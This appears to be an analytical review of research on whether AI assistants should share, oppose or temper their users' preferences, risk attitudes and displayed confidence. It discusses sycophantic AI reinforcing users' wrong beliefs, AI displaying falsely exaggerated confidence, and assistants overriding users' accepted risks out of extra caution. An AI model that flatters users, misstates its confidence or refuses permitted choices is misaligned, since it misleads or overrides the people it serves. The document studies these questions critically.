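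An opposed adviser is better under some conditions. Evans and Reiche (2023), in *When Is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?*, compare advisers who have to gather their own information. If they can only get coarse information, the contrarian gathers more on average and so gives better advice. It isn't clear how far this applies to AI, since a developer could instruct an assistant to search thoroughly whatever its preferences are.

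### Simulated teams

Fuchs, Passarella and Conti simulated teams whose members had different risk attitudes in *Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (2024). Although the paper is about people working with AI, every team member was a program. Two agents had to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding cells that ended the run in failure. The researchers trained each agent separately and used penalties for going near those cells to give it no, low, medium or high risk aversion.

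A third program, the manager, chose which agent was in control. It had its own safety limit and stepped in whenever the team came too close to a failure cell. The researchers added the number of steps to the number of interventions, so lower scores were better, and compared each team's average over 50 runs with the best score possible under that manager's limit. These are some of the results when the manager stepped in at a distance of one cell:

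| Agents' risk aversion | Angle Cliff (best possible: 8) | Maze (best possible: 15) | Hallways (best possible: 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None and low | 9.55 | 15.5 | 15.0 |
| Low and medium | 8.0 | 17.0 | 15.0 |
| Medium and high | 8.0 | 17.0 | 15.0 |

Fuchs and colleagues point to two teams that did well with agents whose attitudes were close to the manager's: the low-and-medium team on Angle Cliff and the none-and-low team in the Maze. In the Maze, the shortest route passed next to a failure cell. The more cautious teams took a detour, which the manager couldn't prevent because neither agent would take the short route. A user who would accept a small risk to save time could face the same problem if their assistant never offers that option.

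These results only weakly support matching. The most cautious team got a perfect score on Angle Cliff, and the mix of attitudes made no difference on Hallways. More importantly, every agent reached the goal in every test, even the one with no aversion to going near danger. Caution therefore had no accidents to prevent, and the scores could reflect only its drawbacks. If the shortcut in the Maze had sometimes ended in failure, the detour might have been worth taking.

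### Is a matched assistant a yes-man?

Some people worry that an assistant that shares its user's preferences will be sycophantic, meaning that it will tend to agree with its user even when the facts don't warrant it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives a precise account of the damage sycophancy can do, even to a user who reasons perfectly.

Let p(h) be how strongly a user believes hypothesis h. The user tells the assistant one hypothesis, h\*, which they pick with probability p(h\*). An unbiased assistant would reply with evidence from the world. A sycophantic one replies with evidence d drawn from p(d | h\*), which is the evidence one would expect to see if h\* were true. The user doesn't know this and updates by Bayes' rule. Averaged over the hypotheses users might state and the evidence they might get, the new belief in h is

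Σ_d [p(d | h) p(h) / Σ_h′ p(d | h′) p(h′)] × Σ_h\* p(d | h\*) p(h\*).

The last sum equals the denominator of the fraction, so they cancel. This leaves Σ_d p(d | h) p(h), which is p(h). On average, users believe what they believed before, so they get no closer to the truth.

Individual users do change their minds, however. Suppose 100 people are trying to discover a rule for sequences of three numbers. The true rule is "any even numbers", but each person gives it a 40% chance and gives "even numbers that go up by two" a 60% chance. Suppose also that one in ten sequences of even numbers goes up by two. About 60 people will propose the narrow rule, and a sycophantic assistant will show them examples that fit it, such as 8-10-12. Their confidence in the wrong rule rises to 94% after one example and 99% after two. If the assistant drew its examples from the true rule instead, the first would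 refute the narrow rule nine times out of ten.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 participants, using a version of the classic psychology puzzle that starts with the sequence 2-4-6. The true rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot gave them a new sequence. The chatbot's instructions differed between groups.

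| Chatbot's instructions | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show random even sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to praise the participant's thinking, and 11.8% found the rule. Participants did about as badly with the ordinary chatbot, GPT-5.1, as with the one told to confirm, and neither chatbot needed false examples to mislead people. The evidence is weaker for some comparisons than for others. The difference in discovery rates between the confirming and contradicting groups could easily be chance, and people in the random group were more likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating (16% against 2% in the confirming group).

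Random examples led to about twice as many discoveries as examples chosen to contradict the user's guess. One possible reason is that a contradicting example can suggest another wrong rule. In the paper's example, 2-8-14 refutes "goes up by two" but still goes up in equal steps. If so, evidence that didn't depend on the user's guess helped most.

None of this requires the assistant's preferences to differ from its user's, since both want to find the rule. Batista and Griffiths similarly distinguish AI that aligns with people's values from AI that aligns with their views. Matched diagnostic software would use the clinician's four-to-one ratio but still report a 30% risk when the clinician guessed 15%.

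There is some evidence that people want this combination. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 participants eight everyday dilemmas and three AI advisers. They used a questionnaire to work out which values each participant put first and which option those values favoured. For example, a participant who put family first might have to choose between a promotion and more time with their children. One adviser would recommend the family time for family reasons, another would recommend it for career reasons, and the third would recommend the promotion because the money would help the family.

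In 40% of choices about whom to ask for advice, participants picked the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite option. They picked each of the others about 30% of the time. However, the researchers inferred what each participant's values favoured and didn't ask what the participant would do, so some may have picked the "opposite" advice because they already agreed with it. Preferences shifted towards the fully matched adviser when participants considered using the advisers for new tasks. The share who wanted no adviser was 12% for consultation and 38% for letting one act on their behalf.

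The harder problem for the matching view is practical, because preferences and opinions are easy to separate in a theoretical model but may be much harder to separate in training data. Developers often train assistants on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them. An assistant that learns its user's preferences from these ratings could therefore learn to share the user's opinions too.

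### Tailored arguments are not matched goals

An assistant can also appear to share its user's values without serving them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) reports a study in which 240 people who had invested before ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI, and ranked them again. All six possible rankings were defensible. The researchers assigned the AI's ranking in advance by rotation, so its recommendation did not depend on what the participant wanted.

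The experiment varied two kinds of personalisation separately. With style-based personalisation, the AI adapted the tone and length of its messages to the participant's personality. With context-based personalisation, it tied its arguments to the participant's work, income, age and values. For example, it might tell someone who valued security that a stock suited people who prefer a lasting investment to a quick profit. The AI's evidence and the order of its arguments were the same in every group, and even the unpersonalised AI saw the participant's first ranking and reasons.

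Context-based personalisation raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, and it moved rankings towards the AI's. Style-based personalisation had a smaller effect, from 40.8% to 53.3%, which was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Neither kind clearly changed how trustworthy, intelligent or correct participants thought the AI was. Participants' ratings of how likely they were to invest in each stock did not clearly change either, so personalisation may have affected their underlying opinions less than their rankings.

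The study therefore shows that tailoring can change decisions, but it doesn't test whether a matched assistant improves them. The AI's ranking was unrelated to the participant's values, so there is no reason to think it suited the people who moved towards it better than their original ranking. Someone who favours matching should therefore want the user's values to determine what the assistant recommends. If those values only affect how it argues, the assistant becomes more persuasive, but its goals may have nothing to do with the user's.

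### Which preferences should the assistant copy?

The most serious weakness of the matching view is that people often don't know what their preferences are, or have preferences that conflict. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of retirement savings. Someone who dislikes risk may choose the safe option for every investment, but will then very likely have much less money when they retire. They cite an estimate by the investment firm Charles Schwab that $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 would have grown to $389,519 in a conservative portfolio and $892,028 in an aggressive one. The aggressive portfolio's largest loss was 44.4%, compared with 14.0% for the conservative one.

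A person can dislike both short-term investment losses and the prospect of a poorer retirement. An assistant that copied their caution about each investment would make a poorer retirement more likely. It has to follow one preference or the other, and the person's everyday choices may not show which one they would endorse after thinking about it.

Measuring the preferences is difficult too. In a common method, people choose repeatedly between a safer bet and a riskier one. In the version by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury, the safer bet pays $2.00 or $1.60 and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rises from 10% to 100% over ten choices. Someone who cares only about the average payoff picks the safer bet four times and then switches. Depending on the condition, between 56% and 81% of participants picked the safer bet more than four times, so they were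 risk averse.

An assistant could treat the switching point as a measure of its user's risk attitude, but Clatterbuck and colleagues report that different methods of measuring risk attitudes give inconsistent results, and that hypothetical choices don't predict real ones. Risk attitudes also change with the stakes. The economist Hans Binswanger offered lotteries to farmers in India, with some prizes larger than a month's income, and the farmers became more cautious as the sums grew. An assistant that learned from its user's small purchases might therefore take too much risk with the user's house.

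Some pairs of choices don't fit any single set of values for money. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a bet with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. An assistant that assigned a fixed value to each sum and maximised the average value could not reproduce both choices. It would need a more complicated model of its user's attitude to risk, or have to treat one of the choices as a mistake.

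Developers could let users adjust a default setting instead of trying to copy their risk attitudes exactly. Some philosophers think the default should be cautious when the user's attitude is unknown. In Letterie and Swank's model, an assistant that gets its user's leaning slightly wrong does almost no harm, but doubling the error quadruples the loss. If two reasonable ways of measuring the same person's risk attitude give very different results, at least one of them could produce an assistant that is supposed to match the user but doesn't.

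## The view that the assistant should err where the user does not

An assistant that resembles its user too closely may make the same mistakes. If a radiologist and the software both tend to miss faint tumours, the software doesn't help in the cases where the radiologist most needs it. Some researchers therefore want an assistant that errs in different cases from its user. Such an assistant might rank options differently from its user, flag too many cases, or even display the wrong level of confidence, as long as the user chooses better as a result.

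On both this view and the matching view, the user's preferences determine what counts as a good outcome. The two views differ on whether an assistant that serves those preferences should also share them.

### Shortlists that remove tempting mistakes

Many assistants narrow a long list to a few options and leave the final choice to a person. In Song and colleagues' model, the assistant ranks all the items and shows its top k, and the user picks the one they rank highest. Each party has a true order of preference, but both rankings are noisy and sometimes put items out of order.

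In their example, a map shows Alice two of three possible routes. She truly prefers x1 to x2 and x2 to x3, but 10% of the time she mistakenly puts x2 first. Only the best route has any value to her.

| Routes shown | How often Alice picks x1 |
|---|---|
| All three | 90% |
| x1 and x2 (matches her ranking) | 90% |
| x1 and x3 | 100% |
| x2 and x3 | 0% |

The matched shortlist doesn't help Alice because it contains the only two routes she confuses. An assistant that wrongly ranks x3 above x2 leaves out x2, the one bad choice she might make. But if it leaves out x1, she cannot correct the mistake. A mismatched assistant that shows x1 and x3 most of the time, but drops x1 more than 10% of the time, is worse for Alice than no assistant.

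Alice can make only one kind of mistake, which is unrealistic. For much of their analysis, Song and colleagues use the Mallows model, in which any order is possible but orders further from the truth are less likely. The probability of a ranking is proportional to exp(−φd), where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order and φ measures accuracy. When φ = 1, each extra pair in the wrong order makes a ranking about 2.7 times less likely. With three items, such a user puts x1 ahead of x2 73% of the time and ahead of x3 84% of the time, so x3 is still the safer item to put next to x1.

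The assistant can be noisy too. If it has the same accuracy as the user and shows two of the three items, the results are:

| Assistant's true ranking | How often it leaves out x1 | How often the user gets x1 |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 67% |
| x1, x2, x3 (matched) | 9% | 69% |
| x1, x3, x2 | 9% | 74% |
| x2, x1, x3 | 24% | 56% |
| x2, x3, x1 | 67% | 25% |

An assistant that shares the user's favourite item but ranks the others differently helps the user more than one with the same ranking as the user, but if it disagrees about the favourite, the user is worse off than with no help. Song and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Swapping two items in the assistant's ranking helps the user if they are the two the user values least, and hurts if one of them is the user's favourite. When only the favourite has value, the best assistant puts it first and ranks the rest in the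 reverse of the user's order.

An assistant that knows the user's favourite should show only that item if it never makes mistakes. But the noisy assistant in the table would put x1 first only 67% of the time, so showing a second item helps guard against its mistakes.

The case for disagreement is weaker when several options are good. If x2 is nearly as good as x1, confusing them does little harm, and replacing x2 with a bad option removes a good fallback. Song and colleagues find that swapping two items below the top helps when one other item is far more valuable than both, the user is reasonably accurate, and the two items are well apart in the user's ranking. It hurts when both items are nearly as good as the best one. It also usually hurts when the user is very inaccurate, because such a user may pick the bad option the assistant added.

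This last result makes their advice to designers look too simple. They suggest focusing less on personalisation when people don't know their own preferences well, but in their analysis very noisy users usually do better with a matched assistant, unless the disagreement is only about the items they value least. The users who gain most from a mismatch seem to be those who make occasional, predictable mistakes.

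A defender of matching could also accept the whole model. An assistant that shared Alice's preferences completely, and knew which two routes she confuses, would show her x1 and x3, the "misaligned" shortlist, so that she gets her best route. The model therefore shows that a good shortlist need not consist of the user's top choices, but not that the assistant has to want something different from the user. Different preferences would matter mainly if the designer couldn't build an assistant that knows where its user goes wrong.

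### One shortlist for many users

A map or streaming service has users with different tastes, so a single assistant can't match all of them. Song and colleagues consider two aims for it. One is to maximise total welfare, the sum of the expected benefits to each type of user, weighted by how common that type is. The other is uplift, which means that every type gains.

An assistant that maximises total welfare does not need to randomise, because it can always show the shortlist that is best on average. Finding that shortlist is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every large case, but the researchers' program took less than three minutes with 20 items and 720 types of user.

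The shortlist that is best on average can be terrible for a minority. If 99% of users have one set of tastes and 1% have completely different ones, the assistant will serve the 99%, and the others may do worse than they would have alone. Some randomness can help, because if the assistant occasionally shows the minority's favourite, the minority gains a lot and the majority can usually ignore it. Song and colleagues prove that in some settings a noisier assistant achieves uplift while a more accurate one doesn't.

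They also give conditions that guarantee uplift. With one type of user, it is enough for the assistant to be as accurate as the user and to agree on the position of every item the user values at all, even if the two disagree completely about the worthless ones. With several types of user who each value only their favourite item, the assistant can guarantee uplift by showing all the favourites and nothing else, as long as they fit on the list and at least one other item is left out. If they don't fit, there may be no way to benefit everyone.

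Song and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on about 5,000 people's sushi rankings. Each menu offered three of five kinds of sushi, and the researchers added random mistakes to the simulated diners' choices. Once the diners were accurate enough, fewer of them gained from any of the menus as their accuracy rose further, because someone who rarely chooses badly has little to gain from a shorter menu and may lose their favourite.

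These results assume that the assistant knows how common each set of tastes is, that all users are equally choosy, and that the order of the list doesn't affect what people pick, though real users tend to favour whatever is at the top. The study also didn't have people choose from a shortlist, so it can't show whether their mistakes are predictable enough for a designer to exploit.

In a crowdsourcing experiment, *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) set separate limits on two kinds of AI error: losing a right answer that the participant already had, and failing to supply one that the participant had missed. Each participant kept a set of three candidate answers. Participants lost fewer right answers when the first limit was stricter, and recovered more when the second was. This suggests that designers can control the two errors separately, but it doesn't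 show which one they should accept more of when they can't reduce both.

### An experiment with opposite errors

*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people do better with an AI that makes the opposite mistakes to their own. The study recruited 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's researchers by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and deciding whether the blood is flowing or has stalled.

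Each participant labelled 140 videos in four stages (the paper's abstract gives the total as 150). They practised on 20 videos, then labelled 40 alone without learning the answers, which measured their skill. They then labelled 40 with an AI's recommendations and saw the right answer each time. For the final 40, they had the AI's recommendations but no feedback. Half of the videos in each stage showed stalls.

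The AI was simulated, so the researchers could control exactly how often it was wrong. All three versions were right 75% of the time, but they differed in their true positive rates (the share of stalls flagged) and true negative rates (the share of flowing vessels left unflagged). A developer could produce similar differences in a real system by moving its decision threshold.

| Assistant | True positive rate | True negative rate | Users alone | Users with AI |
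|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 75% | 75% | 66% | 72% |
| Reluctant to flag | 55% | 95% | 66% | 72% |
| Quick to flag | 95% | 55% | 68% | 77% |

On their own, participants caught 57% of stalls and recognised 75% of flowing vessels. The assistant that was quick to flag stalls therefore had the opposite tendency from most users, while the reluctant one shared theirs. The quick-to-flag assistant led to the largest gain, but across all participants the differences between assistants were not statistically significant. The study was also so small that it would probably have missed a modest difference.

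Results varied with skill. The 16 weakest participants improved from 51% to 67%, whichever assistant they had, but remained less accurate than the AI. The nine strongest scored 88% with and without it. The authors' case for opposite errors rests on the 33 participants in the middle:

| Assistant | Participants | Alone | With AI | Number who beat the AI's 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 12 | 66% | 70% | 2 |
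| Reluctant to flag | 13 | 68% | 72% | 5 |
| Quick to flag | 8 | 70% | 80% | 6 |

Only the group with the quick-to-flag assistant improved significantly. This is encouraging, but the group had just eight people, and its extra gain of six points is between two and three videos out of 40. A significant gain in one group and insignificant gains in the others don't establish that the gains differ. The researchers report a significant difference between the three groups' accuracy, but that test combined scores from before and after they got the AI. They don't report testing whether some assistants improved accuracy more than others, the comparison that matters most here.

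The participants' behaviour gives this view some independent support. They accepted about 80% of each assistant's correct recommendations. They rejected 68% of the quick-to-flag assistant's wrong recommendations, compared with 48% of the reluctant one's. Most of the quick-to-flag assistant's mistakes were false alarms about flowing vessels, which participants were already good at recognising.

They apparently did this without understanding the assistant's tendencies. Of the 16 people with the quick-to-flag assistant who answered a question about its mistakes, only five said it made more errors on flowing vessels. Ten thought its errors were evenly split. Some participants said they watched the video again when the AI reported a stall they hadn't seen, which could explain the benefit. Others followed the AI only when they were unsure. All four of the mid-skilled people who did this with the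 quick-to-flag assistant improved, while four of the five who did it with the balanced assistant got worse. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that how people respond to a flag could matter as much as how the AI is tuned.

### Why opposite errors aren't enough

A calculation shows that combining a party that misses many cases with one that misses few does not always work well. Suppose a user catches 60% of real cases (the true positive rate) and correctly leaves 90% of the others alone (the true negative rate). One assistant leans the opposite way, with a true positive rate of 95% and a true negative rate of 55%. Another leans the same way as the user, with rates of 55% and 95%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is 75% for all three.

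If their errors are independent and the clinic acts whenever either party flags a case, the team with the opposite-leaning assistant misses only 0.40 × 0.05 = 2% of real cases, but it correctly leaves alone only 0.90 × 0.55 = 49.5% of the rest. The table gives both rates and the balanced accuracy.

| Rule | Opposite-leaning assistant | Same-leaning assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if either flags | 0.98 and 0.495: **0.74** | 0.82 and 0.855: **0.84** |
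| Flag only if both flag | 0.57 and 0.955: **0.76** | 0.33 and 0.995: **0.66** |

The same-leaning assistant does much better under the first rule. The opposite-leaning assistant does better under the second, but the highest balanced accuracy any fixed rule can achieve by combining that assistant's yes-or-no answers with the user's is 0.76.

This happens because the user's main problem is missed cases, and the opposite-leaning assistant's flags are weak evidence. It flags real cases only about twice as often as other cases (0.95 against 0.45). The same-leaning assistant flags real cases 11 times as often (0.55 against 0.05), so it is usually worth believing when it flags a case that the user did not. The opposite-leaning assistant is most reliable when it does not flag a case, but the user rarely raises false alarms for it to correct.

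The opposite-leaning assistant can still be the better one if the user checks its flags and learns something from checking. Suppose the user keeps all their own flags and looks again at any case that only the assistant flagged. If they accept a fraction a of the true flags and b of the false ones, balanced accuracy is

- 0.75 + 0.19a − 0.2025b with the opposite-leaning assistant
- 0.75 + 0.11a − 0.0225b with the same-leaning assistant.

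For a user who checks equally well with either assistant, the opposite-leaning one is better when a, the share of true flags the user accepts, is more than 2.25 times b, the share of false flags the user accepts. If the user accepts 80% of true flags and 20% of false ones, the score would be 0.86 with the opposite-leaning assistant and 0.83 with the other. If the user accepts 80% and 60%, the scores would be 0.78 and 0.82. So opposite tuning helps only if users are fairly good at telling the assistant's false flags from its true ones.

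In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent. A blurred video, for example, is hard for both a person and an AI. If errors overlapped as much as possible, the same-leaning assistant would catch only stalls that the user would have caught anyway. The "either flags" rule would then score 0.75 with both assistants, and the same-leaning one would lose its advantage. A designer therefore can't choose between the assistants from error rates alone, without knowing which cases each party gets wrong.

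The same calculation helps explain the blood-vessel experiment. If we again assume independent errors, we can use each group's accuracy before it had the AI to estimate how the "either flags" rule would have done, then compare that with how participants did.

| Assistant | Predicted if either party's flag counted | Participants' actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 73% | 72% |
| Reluctant to flag | 76% | 72% |
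| Quick to flag | 70% | 77% |

People with the quick-to-flag assistant did better than they would have by accepting every flag. People with the assistant that was reluctant to flag might have done better by trusting its flags more, since it was nearly always right when it reported a stall. If so, part of the apparent advantage of opposite errors arose because users put too little trust in the flags of an assistant that shared their tendency. Telling them that its flags were reliable might have narrowed the difference.

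### Displaying the wrong confidence on purpose

An assistant can also compensate for people's tendency to underweight good advice. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried to correct this by making the AI look more confident than it should be.

They first collected data on how people respond to advice in four tasks: identifying the period of a painting, recognising a city from a photograph, spotting sarcasm, and guessing someone's income level from census data. In each task, between 49 and 79 participants answered 32 two-option questions. They marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the AI's position on the same slider, and could then move their own. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of an earlier group of people. Participants knew it was about 80% accurate but didn't find out whether individual answers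 were right.

Participants changed their response about half the time. The researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would move the slider and another to predict how far. They then used this simulated person to find the display that led to the best final answers. If A is the logarithm of the odds that the AI gives to one option, the displayed probability is

1 / (1 + exp(−sign(A)(α|A| + β))).

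With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the AI's actual confidence. Increasing α exaggerates differences in confidence, and increasing β raises the minimum confidence shown. For example, with α = 1 and β = 1, an actual confidence of 60% is shown as 80%, and 90% is shown as 96%. Neither parameter changes the AI's recommended answer.

In simulations, the fitted display raised final accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. The researchers then tested it on new participants in the United States, randomly assigning 50 per task to the original or the modified advice. Accuracy and confidence in the right answer rose more with the modified advice on nearly all the tasks. The researchers repeated two tasks in the United Kingdom with the same display, and the modified advice raised accuracy by 8.5 points more for paintings and 1.7 points more for cities. The improvement in accuracy was statistically significant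 when they combined the data from both countries.

These experiments show that honest confidence doesn't always lead to the best decisions. But it isn't clear that the display helped people judge when to trust the AI. On paintings, participants alone were right 64% of the time and the AI 90%, so almost anything that made people follow the AI more would have helped.

A smaller follow-up by Vodrahalli and colleagues points in this direction. They randomly assigned 100 people to four displays for the painting task. Two displays showed the same confidence for every answer, so they gave no information about which answers were reliable. After adjusting for participants' first answers, accuracy rose by 19.0 points with the honest display, 28.5 with the fitted one, and 29.1 with one that was always highly confident. If a constant display works as well as a fitted one, most of the benefit probably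 came from greater reliance on the AI. Participants with the fitted display reached 83% accuracy, still below the AI's own, so letting the AI decide would have been more accurate.

Exaggerated confidence is riskier when the AI is less accurate. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI displayed an average confidence of 60%, 70% or 80%.

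| Average displayed confidence | Improvement in participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 7.2 points |

The overconfident AI led people to accept more of its wrong answers, and only 26% of people noticed that it was overconfident. The two studies aren't necessarily in conflict. Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted their display to people's behaviour, while Li and colleagues simply raised or lowered the AI's confidence. The AI also had a larger advantage over people on some of Vodrahalli's tasks. But a designer who doesn't know how accurate an AI will be after release can't tell which result to expect.

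### Does it mislead the user?

The obvious objection is that the displayed confidence is false. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that the AI "can mislead the user" in their experiments, and say their methods aren't yet suitable for practical use. In partial defence, they say that people aren't good at using probabilities, so someone who sees an unaltered 70% may not respond to it as they should. A higher number could work as a nudge that helps them take in the AI's information.

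This defence is plausible when the user only needs to choose the likelier answer, but less so when one kind of mistake is much worse than another. Suppose a clinician wants to flag any sample with at least a 20% risk of cancer. With α = 1 and β = 1, the display would show a 30% risk as 14%, because it pushes every probability away from 50%. The clinician would then fail to flag a sample that they would have flagged if they had seen the original figure. Vodrahalli and colleagues note that a designer could fit the display with a different measure of loss when some mistakes are very serious. But the designer would then have to know how each user weighs those mistakes, which isn't necessary if the display shows the unaltered probability.

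An AI's false confidence may also affect people's confidence in themselves. In a later experiment, reported in *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the confidence the AI displayed, and that this could continue after the AI was gone. An AI that exaggerates its confidence could therefore leave people too sure of the decisions they make alone.

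An assistant can adjust its advice without giving false probabilities. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) argues that an algorithm should account for people following only some of its recommendations. A fast route with several difficult turns might be best for a driver who obeys every instruction, but a slower route with fewer chances to go wrong might be better for one who ignores some. The assistant can recommend the slower route without misstating how long either one takes, although it should probably explain why it isn't recommending the fastest.

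### What happens when users adapt

The other major objection is that users will learn to adjust for the confidence the AI displays. If an AI displays 80% confidence but is right 60% of the time, users may start to read 80% as 60%. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed users' behavior does not change over time.

People can adapt quickly under the right conditions. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 participants to judge whether an AI's answers were right, using only its stated confidence. The task was supposedly to decide which colour of dot was more common, but the numbers were equal, so participants couldn't check the answers. They received feedback after each of 50 trials. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end.

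This was about as good as the 86% that people reached with the AI whose confidence wasn't shifted in either direction. Exaggerated confidence is still higher for more reliable answers, so people can correct for it once they learn how high the confidence must be before they should trust an answer. A reversed scale, where higher confidence meant that the AI was less likely to be right, was much harder to learn, and 44% of participants failed to adapt well to it.

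If users adapt like this, exaggerated confidence stops increasing their reliance on the AI. The designer could exaggerate further, but only until the stated probability reaches 100%. However, the participants got immediate feedback, which people often don't have at work. The effect of exaggeration is likely to last longest where users rarely learn the right answer, and there nobody would quickly notice that it was doing harm.

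Adaptation can also go too far. Li and colleagues repeated their city experiment with another 126 people, but told them whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback during practice. This time, 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised the problem. They accepted fewer of its wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones, so their overall results didn't significantly improve. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found something similar in a betting task. After seeing the AI make confident mistakes, people bet less on its answers. They later got better again at judging when it was right, but still bet too little, and the team earned less.

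### Confidence that fits the user

A more honest approach is to give users probabilities that take their own judgement into account. Suppose an AI reports a 70% risk of illness for each of 100 patients. The doctor is doubtful about 50 of them, and 25 of these are ill. The doctor is confident that the other 50 are ill, and 45 of them are. The AI is calibrated overall, since 70 of the 100 are ill, but its estimate is too high for the first group and too low for the second. Multicalibration corrects the estimate for each group separately, so the AI would report 50% for the first and 90% for the second. Unlike an exaggerated display, these numbers are accurate for the patients they describe.

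Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this with a card game. They use "alignment" to mean that an outcome never becomes less likely as the person's and the AI's confidence in it increase, which is different from having the same preferences. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, saw the AI's probability, and could then change their guess. The full study had 703 participants. The researchers compared four groups of about 100 people each and used data from the rest to fit the correction.

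In one group, the researchers chose the visible cards so that players' confidence and the AI's were poorly aligned. Correcting the AI's probabilities by multicalibration raised the share of best possible guesses by about two percentage points. The evidence for this improvement was strong when the player's first guess was already the best one, but weak when it wasn't. The gain is small, and the AI must know the user's confidence, which may mean asking for a first judgement every time.

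Alignment may have a larger benefit over time, because it makes the AI easier to learn to use. Imagine a doctor with four levels of confidence and an AI that can display 11 different probabilities. If the AI's confidence isn't aligned with the doctor's, the doctor may have to learn the best choice for each of 44 combinations. With perfect alignment, the doctor only has to learn four cut-offs for the AI's probability, one for each level of their own confidence. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) prove a general version of this in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*. Over T decisions, with H levels of human confidence and B levels of AI confidence, the total loss from learning can grow at least as fast as √(HBT) in the worst case. With perfect alignment, a simple learning method keeps it to the order of √(HT log T), however many levels of confidence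 the AI has.

They also tested the method on data from two experiments with people, including those that Vodrahalli and colleagues collected, and found that it could still help when alignment was imperfect. The method was a computer program, though, so the tests don't show that people would learn as efficiently. The method also assumes that the decision maker finds out afterwards what the right choice was. A trader can find out by watching the price of a stock they decided not to buy, but a judge setting bail often can't.

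## The view that the assistant should be more cautious than the user

An assistant might know that its user doesn't mind a 40-minute flight connection and still refuse to book one shorter than two hours. People who favour this kind of caution point to harms that are irreversible or fall on other people, and to the developer's share of the blame when an AI agent causes them.

The argument from irreversible harm doesn't always support giving an assistant different preferences from its user's. Suppose an assistant clearing space on a laptop finds a folder with a 5% chance of holding the only copy of something its user needs. The user can still delete the folder tomorrow if the assistant keeps it, but may not be able to recover it if the assistant deletes it. An assistant that shared its user's preferences would already take into account how bad a permanent loss would be. Extra caution helps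 when the assistant may have misjudged what the user cares about, or when the user hasn't realised how much they could lose.

Harm to other people is a better reason to depart from the user's attitude to risk, as with the self-driving car whose owner likes to speed. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that boldness can also spread. Traffic in Chicago sometimes moves at 20 miles per hour over the speed limit, and cautious drivers have to speed up too because driving much slower than everyone else is dangerous. Many bold AI agents could put similar pressure on cautious people in a market, for example by driving up prices.

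The argument about developers starts from the idea that whoever supervises an agent is responsible for what it does. In an example that Clatterbuck and colleagues take from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, an adult who talks a child into robbing a bank is to blame even if the child carries the gun. They apply this to AI agents, which can't yet be held responsible for what they do. When a Google self-driving car hit a bus in 2016, Google, which monitored and updated the car, accepted some responsibility. Developers can also bear responsibility when a person is supervising. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian while a test driver was supervising it. The driver reported believing that an automatic braking system was on, but Uber had disabled it.

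On this view, a developer who knows about a risk and does too little about it is reckless, and one who never tests for it is negligent. Letting users choose their own settings shifts some of the responsibility to them, but perhaps not all. Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that a developer could responsibly offer a financial assistant that might put all of a client's money into lottery tickets, even if the client asked for such an assistant.

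### Choosing for people whose attitude is unknown

Developers often have to pick a default before they know anything about a user. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks they should assume the most cautious attitude that a reasonable person could have. In her example, a carpool driver finds that the rear seatbelts are broken. The driver needs every passenger's permission to set off without fixing the belts, but can fix them and make everyone late without asking, even if it turns out that all the passengers would rather have taken the risk.

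Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that this argument counts the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of denying them gains. If a financial planner is more cautious than the client, the client is less likely to lose money but also less likely to make a lot of it. The client has lost a chance at something they value and so has grounds for complaint. Treating that as a lesser harm assumes a strong kind of risk aversion, which the argument was supposed to justify.

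The threshold formula for breast samples can make this disagreement more precise. Suppose a developer must choose one setting for everyone, and an unwanted gamble is k times as bad for a cautious user as an unwanted safe choice is for a bold one. The cautious setting does less total harm if the share of cautious users is above 1/(1 + k). That threshold is 50% if the two harms are equal, 20% if k is 4, and 1% if k is 99. Buchak's principle would protect even a tiny minority, which amounts to making k very large.

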